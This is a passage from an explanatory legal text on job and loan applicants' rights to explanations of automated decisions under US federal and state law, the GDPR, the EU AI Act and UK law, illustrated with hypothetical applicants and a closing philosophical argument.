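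This is mildly encouraging, since a cheap message changed some people's behaviour. But the borrowers hadn't recently been refused credit, and the emails didn't explain a decision. A refused applicant may be more motivated to act, or may throw the letter away. The experiment also measured whether people managed their credit better, not whether they found mistakes. To test that, a lender could add the recorded values to a random selection of its notices and count how many applicants in each group successfully disputed an error.

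## Rights of job applicants in the United States and the new state laws

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, but no general federal law requires employers to do the same for rejected job applicants. Employers may not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, and an applicant who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency. The employer will normally respond with its own account, but the applicant has to file first, and most people rejected by software have nothing to base a charge on.

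### Consumer reports in hiring

The main exception comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers hiring as well as credit. It applies when an employer uses a *consumer report*, meaning information about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or finances that an outside company supplies for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. In hiring, the most common example is a criminal background check. The employer must:

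1. tell the applicant in a separate document before ordering the report, and get written permission;
2. send the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it;
3. send an adverse action notice after the rejection, naming the company that supplied the report and explaining how to dispute errors.

Borrowers have no equivalent of the second step. Maria can ask a credit bureau for her own file at any time, but her lender doesn't have to show her the report before refusing her. A job applicant whose background check lists a stranger's conviction can point this out before the employer decides, but the report may not be corrected in time. The company that supplied it normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, while many employers wait only about five working days before rejecting the applicant. FCRA sets no minimum wait, and employers don't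 have to keep the job open. The applicant also has to guess which part of the report caused the problem, because FCRA doesn't require employers to give reasons.

These duties depend on where the information came from. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* points out that they can apply whether a recruiter, a fixed rule or a machine learning model uses a consumer report. But an employer that runs its own model on the CVs it receives isn't using a consumer report, so FCRA gives the applicants it rejects no rights.

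Applicants can generally sue an employer that skips either of the first two steps. If the violation was deliberate, the employer can owe each person $100 to $1,000 even without proof of financial loss, so a lawsuit on behalf of many applicants can involve very large sums.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software screens candidates for companies such as Microsoft and PayPal, according to Fortune (2026). Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold secretly collects information about applicants, much of it sensitive or wrong, and scores each applicant from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs say this "match score" is a consumer report and that Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency, with the same duties as a company that sells background checks. They also rely on a similar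 California law.

TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) describes a platform that combines CVs with public professional information, employers' data and proprietary data sets. Employers may never read the applications of people the platform ranks low. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs say the software also labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

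If the plaintiffs win, employers would have to show applicants their scores before rejecting them. Sam, the hypothetical candidate a language model rejected for limited database experience, could then see the mistake in time to correct it.

The wording of FCRA gives the plaintiffs a serious argument. The statute defines a consumer reporting agency as a company that regularly assembles *or evaluates* information about people to supply reports to others, and a score is plausibly an evaluation. The CFPB similarly argued in Circular 2024-06, issued in October 2024, that a company could qualify by collecting people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with its guidance on credit algorithms, so the plaintiffs can still argue from the statute but no longer have the regulator's support.

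Eightfold disputes the claims and has said that it works with data that candidates choose to share or its customers provide. The source of the data matters legally. If Eightfold only processes the CV that an applicant sent to the employer, it looks like a supplier of software that the employer operates, but adding information from elsewhere would make it look much more like a background-check company.

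An earlier case may help Eightfold. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency when lenders used its software to assess borrowers. The court reasoned that the lenders evaluated the borrowers, and that Fannie Mae's purpose was to help itself buy mortgages. The second reason applies poorly to Eightfold, because scores are a large part of what it sells. Even if the plaintiffs win, the court could base its ruling only on the outside data, which would leave applicants unprotected when software scores nothing but their CVs.

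Eightfold moved the case to federal court on 2 March 2026 and had until 20 April to seek dismissal, according to AI CERTs. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the main question as open on 1 October 2026.

### Colorado's second attempt

States have gone further than the federal government, and Colorado has gone furthest. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. The legislature later postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and it never took effect.

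Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in employment, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services.

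The attorney general adopted the detailed rules on 19 November (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the xAI case could delay the new law, and the case was still pending in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 3 December, Staney still gave 1 January as the law's start date.

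### When a model "materially influences" a decision

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a system only if it *materially influences* a decision. This means the system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The Act can still apply when a recruiter makes the final choice.

An applicant would find it hard to prove influence because they can't see what the recruiter saw, so the rules shift the burden of proof. Staney quotes a provision that presumes material influence if a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. An employer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the recruiter, such as what else they looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree with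 the score.

An October draft had also required the output to be consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who agrees with a low score may indeed have reached the same view independently, but only the employer can show how its recruiter reached a decision, so it makes sense for the employer to supply the evidence. Under New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool.

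The Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review, a gap that language models could make important. Suppose an employer's software summarises Sam's CV, leaves out the database work and gives no score. A recruiter who reads only the summary could reject Sam because of the omission, yet the employer could plausibly argue that the Act doesn't apply. Such errors are realistic, since language models overlooked many missing qualifications in Roy and colleagues' tests.

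### What a rejected applicant receives

Before using a covered system, the deployer must tell people about it, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it;
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
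- an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and ask for human review.

The Act doesn't expressly require reasons for a decision. A description of the system's role could be as brief as "we used an automated score to select candidates for interview", which wouldn't tell Sam why the score was low. The 2024 law would have required deployers to disclose the "principal reason or reasons" for a decision.

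The attorney general's office tried to restore the missing requirement through its rules. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed that deployers state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If one of the reasons was a score, they would also have to disclose it and the personal data behind it. A deployer that couldn't explain the reasons accurately would break the law. The CFPB once gave a similar warning to lenders that used complex models. The department revised the proposal before adopting the final rules, and deployers have to follow the November version.

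Another flaw in the August draft was that applicants could have learned less about their rejection if the employer used a consumer report than if it didn't. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The draft would have let the employer send the other 77 a federal FCRA notice with some added information about the system and their rights, but FCRA notices don't give reasons.

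This problem doesn't arise in lending, because federal law already requires lenders to give reasons. The Act lets them combine the federal and state notices in one letter. Maria's letter would still list her debts as a reason, and would also tell her how to find out where her data came from, correct it and ask for a human review.

### Correcting data and getting a human review

Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants, but SB 26-189 lifts that exclusion for people who want to correct data behind an adverse decision. They can correct facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If a system wrongly recorded that Sam had no database experience, Sam could have the record corrected but couldn't demand a higher score. To benefit, Sam would also need the employer to reconsider the application.

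Two disputes over the October draft concerned what people could find out. Crenshaw argued that disclosing scores would help competitors and fraudsters figure out how a model works. That risk seems small when each person receives only one score. Crenshaw also wanted deployers to name only categories of data sources, such as "public records", arguing that large companies can't trace every supplier. Tracing costs money, but people need to know who holds a wrong record to correct it. FCRA already requires employers to name the agency that supplied a report for that reason.

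The Act defines *meaningful human review* in more detail than most laws. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as the CV itself;
- have training in conducting reviews;
- not simply default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

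The last requirement could be hard to meet with an opaque model, because the reviewer needs an explanation that is at least roughly faithful. The requirement could also help applicants indirectly by giving employers a reason to ask developers for explanations before buying a product.

However, deployers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The 2024 law would have required human review where "technically feasible", so the new wording lets deployers cite cost as well as practicality. Suppose an employer rejects 9,900 of 10,000 applicants and a review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every rejection would take 1,650 hours, which an employer could reasonably call excessive. If only 5% of those rejected asked, reviews would take about 83 hours. Whether review is commercially reasonable should therefore depend more on how many people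 are likely to ask than on how many are rejected.

In hiring, a correction may also come too late. A lender that finds a mistake can still make the loan, but an employer may already have filled the job, and the Act doesn't require the employer to create another.

### Who enforces the Colorado Act

Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure and review duties. If an employer gives no notice or ignores a request for a review, the applicant can complain but can't sue under the Act.

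If the attorney general thinks the deployer can fix a violation, the deployer normally gets 60 days to do so before any lawsuit. That protection doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. For 2026–27, the legislature gave the office $46,190 for the Act, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. That isn't much for a law covering seven areas of life, though the office can also use existing staff.

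People can still sue for discrimination under other state laws, and SB 26-189 strengthens those claims in one respect. It confirms that a developer can be liable along with the deployer if the deployer used the product as intended, with fault divided between them. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, applicants have been arguing for years about whether a developer can be liable at all.

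### California's narrower rules

California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, or that handle or sell a lot of personal data |
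| Role of the model | Materially influences the decision | Substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Notice beforehand | Short public notice | Detailed notice about the system and people's rights |
| Information afterwards | Notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome | On request |
| Human alternative | Review, if commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, but not for many hiring tools |

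The difference in the second row matters most. California's rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter properly considers Sam's score and CV before rejecting Sam, Colorado's Act probably covers the decision and California's rules don't. The industry group CCIA (2026) cited this difference in urging Colorado to narrow its test. California's approach gives employers a reason to involve people, but it could also encourage them to describe a quick glance as a careful review.

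Where California's rules apply, applicants can learn more than Colorado's Act guarantees. They can ask what the system was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. An applicant who receives a score and an explanation of how the system produced it is much more likely to spot an error than one who receives only a list of data types.

A business must normally also let people opt out of the automated process in advance. Under the *appeal exception*, it can choose instead to offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Opting out helps people who distrust the system from the start, while an appeal helps those who discover a problem later.

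Many job applicants will get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. An employer doesn't have to offer them if it uses the system solely to assess people's ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant would often want to dispute that the employer meets these conditions, but has little evidence for doing so. Sam could learn the score and still have no right to ask a human to reconsider it.

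### Other states and federal pre-emption

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people when using AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions. But this notice doesn't explain why an employer rejected a particular person. The same law prohibits AI that has a discriminatory effect and the use of ZIP codes as a proxy for protected traits. Because it is part of the state's human rights law, people can bring discrimination claims themselves.

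Part of Connecticut's new law took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills reports that when employers there give official notice of mass layoffs, they must now disclose whether AI played a role. This may help people study AI's effect on jobs, but it doesn't help applicants who never got an interview.

California's legislature also passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would stop employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025. On 1 October 2026, Mills still described SB 947 as awaiting Newsom's signature, so its status needs checking. Its main protections are for people who already have jobs.

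As of June 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026). President Trump signed an executive order against such rules in December 2025, and a Justice Department task force is also pressuring states, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

### Did Colorado drop the protection that mattered?

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Supporters quoted by AI CERTs say it keeps public notice, correction and human review while removing excessive paperwork. American lenders have sent notices with reasons for decades, which suggests that employers could too. A notice can also help an applicant immediately, whereas applicants might never read an impact assessment.

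Some businesses dispute that the remaining duties are light. The law firm Seyfarth warned that the draft rules could require much more compliance work than the Act alone appeared to. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties, but deployers got about six weeks. The short lead time is a good argument for patience with early mistakes, but not for permanently weaker notices.

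Critics' stronger objection is that disclosure can't replace the provisions Colorado removed. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, these included the duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Even perfect individual notices wouldn't reveal that software accepts one group far less often than another. Under the 2024 law, deployers would have had to look for such disparities themselves, and the attorney general could have demanded their assessments. The new Act requires deployers to keep only the records needed to show that they complied with it, such as which version of a system they used.

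Discrimination remains illegal in Colorado, but it is harder to prove if nobody has to test for it. The loss shouldn't be exaggerated, because applicants couldn't have sued under the 2024 law either. That law never took effect, so nobody knows whether companies would have done serious assessments or just filled in forms.

Advocates also doubt that the surviving rights are strong enough. EPIC, a privacy group, told the attorney general in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, another comment on the draft, argued that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can use a right to review. This seems right, and it is the best argument for treating specific reasons as the most important part of the Colorado rules. Without those reasons, Sam could ask for a human review but couldn't tell the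 reviewer what to check.

Public evidence on how the Act works in practice will be limited. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how often it gave companies time to fix violations. The Act doesn't require anyone to count how many people ask for a review or how many get a different decision.

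## The right to an explanation in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied the same rules to lenders and employers across the European Union since May 2018. An applicant's right to an explanation depends mainly on how much of the decision a computer made. If no human was really involved, the applicant has this right, as the EU's highest court confirmed in February 2025. If a person decided with a model's help, a separate right in the EU's AI Act may apply, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet.

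### How the GDPR's rules fit together

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples in recital 71: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision only if:

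- it needs to do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

In joint guidelines issued in 2017 and revised in 2018, Europe's data protection regulators interpreted the contract exception narrowly. They said automation isn't "necessary" if the organisation could reach its goal in a less intrusive way. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might meet this test.

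An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). These let people ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't list a right to an explanation.

Article 15(1)(h) is the closest the binding text comes to a right to an explanation. It lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, as well as the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. The organisation normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same information without a request, usually around the time it collects the data.

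Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a computer made the decision. For Maria, whose file contains a stranger's loan, the copy could be more useful than an explanation. Her American lender doesn't have to tell her that it recorded a debt ratio of 40%, but a European lender would have to if she asked.

The word "solely" limits the right to an explanation considerably. Under the regulators' guidelines, a deployer can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Some of the banks in the ECB's workshops had a "human in the loop" who only explained decisions to customers, which wouldn't meet that standard. But if a loan officer seriously considers a score and then refuses the loan, Article 22 generally doesn't apply, and neither does the right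 to information about the logic involved.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi soon replied with a paper arguing that the regulation contains no such right.

They pointed out that only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision, and recitals can't create duties by themselves. The European Parliament had proposed putting the right in the binding text, but the final version left it out. They also argued that notices under Articles 13 and 14 can only describe how a system works in general, because organisations give them before deciding anything. Article 15 uses the same words, which suggests that it requires the same general description.

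Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that people can make an Article 15 request after a decision, and that information is "meaningful" only if it helps them use their rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system differs much from explaining a decision, because anyone who knows exactly how a model works and what data went into it can work out the result. This reasoning works for Maria's formula, but much less well for a model made of hundreds of decision trees.

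Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would achieve much even if it existed. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they argued that individuals often lack the time and expertise to use explanations, and that duties on organisations to assess their own systems might protect people better.

The regulators took a middle position in their guidelines. They told organisations to find simple ways to explain the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but didn't require them to disclose the full algorithm. Guidelines don't bind courts, so the argument continued until a case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

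### When a credit score is itself a decision

Before the CJEU could rule on what an explanation must contain, it had to settle who makes the decision when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

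The Wiesbaden court that heard her case saw that this could leave her without an explanation. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the agency wouldn't owe her information about the logic because it hadn't made a decision, and that the bank generally wouldn't have it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Article 22 still covers a score that bank employees nearly always follow, even if they formally make the final decision.

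The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that people don't have to invoke it for it to apply. A credit agency whose scores count as decisions therefore needs one of the three exceptions even if nobody complains.

The phrase "draws strongly" is open to wide interpretation. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on the score. This may not be true of a bank that combines the score with its own checks on income and spending, and an applicant can't see how much weight the bank gave to each. Records of refusals at different scores would show how much the bank relies on the score, but only the bank has them.

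The same reasoning could apply to hiring software, since an employer may draw strongly on a developer's ranking. But credit agencies collect data and calculate scores for their own business, whereas many developers process applications only on an employer's instructions. When they do, the GDPR would normally place the duty to explain on the employer. The employer can still get the necessary information from the developer, and should insist on access to it before buying the software.

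### A refused phone contract

The CJEU settled the older dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The agency challenged the order, claiming trade secrecy. It had told CK her score and said it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the agency had predicted her behaviour.

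That judgment became final, but CK still didn't get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done what was required, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK went back to court. The Vienna judges then had to decide exactly what the agency should disclose, so they appointed an expert, who recommended:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
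- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

This would have let CK recalculate her own score, much as Maria can. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true.

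The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but according to the assessment sent to the phone company, she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether people have a right to verify what they are told, since a company could otherwise send them false information.

### What the explanation must contain

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The court read Article 15 in light of the right to contest in Article 22(3), and used recital 71 to support this reading, because people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling answers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's main objection without contradicting their point about recitals, because the duty comes from Article 15 and the recital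 only helps to interpret it.

The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and easily understood form. The person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. The organisation must provide this explanation even if the model is complicated.

Sending someone the algorithm or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because most people couldn't understand either one. The judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which resembles a counterfactual explanation.

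Maria's lender could probably comply in a few sentences. It could tell her that it scored her on income, debt, length of credit history and recent inquiries, and that her recorded debt ratio of 40% lowered her score by 80 points. It could add that it would have approved her if the ratio had been 10% and everything else the same. She would understand this and also see the mistake.

The CJEU's suggestion would work less well if the lender told her only that she needed an income of $110,000, because she wouldn't learn that it also used her debts. A single counterfactual shouldn't be enough, since people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The court didn't say this explicitly, so lenders may try giving only one.

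The words "actually applied" could matter even more for complex models. An explanation produced by LIME or written by a language model doesn't comply if it misrepresents how the decision was made, however easy it is to read. But the CJEU set no test for accuracy, and it didn't discuss choices such as the baseline in a Shapley calculation.

CK's case shows how the rules on data and on logic work together. The judges held that she could demand the credit profile the agency had actually produced for the phone company, because a profile about her is her personal data. The agency also had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had given her.

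The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum or give CK a general right to check the explanation for herself. This is understandable, because the expert's proposal involved other people's scores. But someone who receives a false explanation that sounds reasonable may have no way to discover that it is false. CK was unusually lucky to have a reason for doubt, because the agency's account was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

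### Trade secrets go to a judge

An Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. An organisation that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant can see.

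This is a sensible compromise, because a judge can compare the secret formula with the explanation even if the applicant never sees the formula, and the company no longer decides the question alone. However, it could be slow and expensive. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the final Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and her case then went back to Vienna because the CJEU only interprets EU law.

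Most explanations, like the one suggested for Maria, reveal too little to need this procedure.

### Enforcement since the judgment

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reacted quickly. On 11 March 2025 it wrote to the trade body that represents credit agencies to make the agencies aware of the right to information about credit scoring. The letter was a warning and didn't order any particular company to act.

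In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to adequately explain automated refusals of credit card applications when customers with good credit standing asked about them. Later that year the Wiesbaden court ruled for the applicant in the original SCHUFA case, holding that she was entitled to a concrete explanation of how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. In 2023 Dutch judges had already ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to explain some automated decisions.

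SCHUFA also introduced a new score in 2026, based on 12 criteria, with points that people can look up and add together. The court cases may not have been the only reason for the change, since critics had attacked its secret formula for years. A scorecard that everyone can read is probably more useful to applicants than the right to request an explanation of a secret one.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

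The GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't help when a human genuinely makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover these cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the provision applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, which that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

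Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk systems. In credit, it includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or produce credit scores, but not those used to detect fraud. In employment, it includes systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, as well as those used for promotion, dismissal and worker monitoring. Some listed systems are not treated as high-risk because they only do preparatory or narrow tasks, but this exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Software that scores borrowers or candidates will therefore usually count as high-risk if it qualifies as "AI", which is uncertain for a traditional scorecard.

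Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Suppose software gives Sam a low score, and a recruiter reads the CV, considers the score and rejects Sam. The employer might have to explain that the software placed Sam in the bottom third, that the recruiter used this ranking to choose which CVs to read closely, and that the recruiter rejected Sam mainly for a lack of database experience.

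| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Decides alone, or produces a score that others draw strongly on | Informs a decision that a human may make |
| Systems covered | Any | High-risk AI, including most credit scoring and recruitment tools |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data, which can be a credit agency | The deployer |
| What the person learns | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
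| Right to contest | Yes, if the decision relies on a contract or consent | None |

The last row shows a serious weakness. Sam could get an explanation under Article 86 and still have no right to make the employer reconsider, except by bringing a claim under another law, such as discrimination law. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a good standard for how detailed explanations should be, but even a detailed explanation can't substitute for a right to a review.

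Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that the article matters only when someone can't get an explanation under the GDPR. An employer that avoids the GDPR by showing that a recruiter really made the decision should therefore fall under Article 86. Applicants rarely know how much the recruiter relied on the score, so they would do best to cite both laws and let the employer work out which one applies.

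### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. Parliament and the Council agreed on a delay in May 2026 and formally adopted it in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include those used in credit and hiring.

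The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the start date for everything it doesn't list separately, and it doesn't list Article 86. On a literal reading, people have had the right to an explanation since that date.

The reasons for the delay support this reading. Parliament and the Council were concerned about the lack of standards and national authorities and the cost of complying without them, but a lender doesn't need a technical standard to explain why it refused someone a loan.

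But Article 86 refers to "high-risk" systems, and the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the delayed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that no credit or hiring system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. Article 111 also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. If that exemption extends to Article 86, a lender could keep an old model for years without owing anyone an explanation under the Act.

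The amending regulation doesn't resolve this, and both readings are plausible. The literal one seems slightly stronger for the start date, since legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 could easily have added it to the list. The exemption for older systems is harder to avoid. Under either reading, many applicants won't know until the end of 2027 that they have anything to ask about, because the section requiring deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them is delayed.

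Few authorities are ready to help people who seek an explanation. When the Future of Privacy Forum published its timeline, only a handful of countries had told the Commission which body would be their main point of contact for the Act. Austria has done more preparation than most. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, prepared for its social ministry, treats an explanation as often necessary before people can claim compensation or go to court.

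Under a revised EU directive on consumer credit, national laws should have given borrowers a separate right to an explanation since 20 November 2026. It applies whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part, and can request a review. If the lender refuses credit, it must also tell the borrower that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive covers most personal loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and borrowers have to rely on their own country's version of the rules. Job applicants have no equivalent right, so the uncertainty over Article 86 matters more to them than to borrowers.

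### Proposals to change the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the AI Act's delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend the GDPR. The GDPR amendments are still under negotiation, and the existing Article 22 remains in force.

The Commission proposes to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would stay, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, a lender with enough staff to review its applications would struggle to show that full automation is necessary. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, and would not remove the explanation afterwards, so it would mainly make automated refusals easier to justify.

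Another proposed change, which could affect explanations more, would let organisations refuse an access request if they considered it an abuse of the GDPR for purposes other than protecting personal data. An applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim could be accused of such abuse, although a central purpose of the right of access is to let people check whether an organisation used their data lawfully. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that predicts the package will weaken workers' data rights, and notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend theirs.

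According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of the European Parliament in its *Ranking* (2026), so the final text could differ a good deal from the Commission's. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

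### The United Kingdom's reform

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, so these protections still apply when a recruiter merely clicks "reject". British courts may take the CJEU's 2025 judgment into account but don't have to follow it, so a refused applicant in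 Britain can't be sure of getting as full an explanation as one in the EU.

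## What a person needs to contest a decision

Laws in the United States and Europe already require some explanations of automated decisions. Whether deployers morally owe people these explanations is a separate question, and the answer helps settle what an explanation should contain. *The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), gives an influential argument that they do.

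### Why deployers might owe people reasons

Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. People need to be able to put their interests to those with power over them, plan around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., saw colleagues lose their jobs because of ratings from a secret, complicated model, and nobody could tell them why. Without knowing how the model worked, they couldn't change their teaching to raise their ratings or show that the ratings were wrong. Vredenburgh thinks informed self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people can't reasonably avoid.

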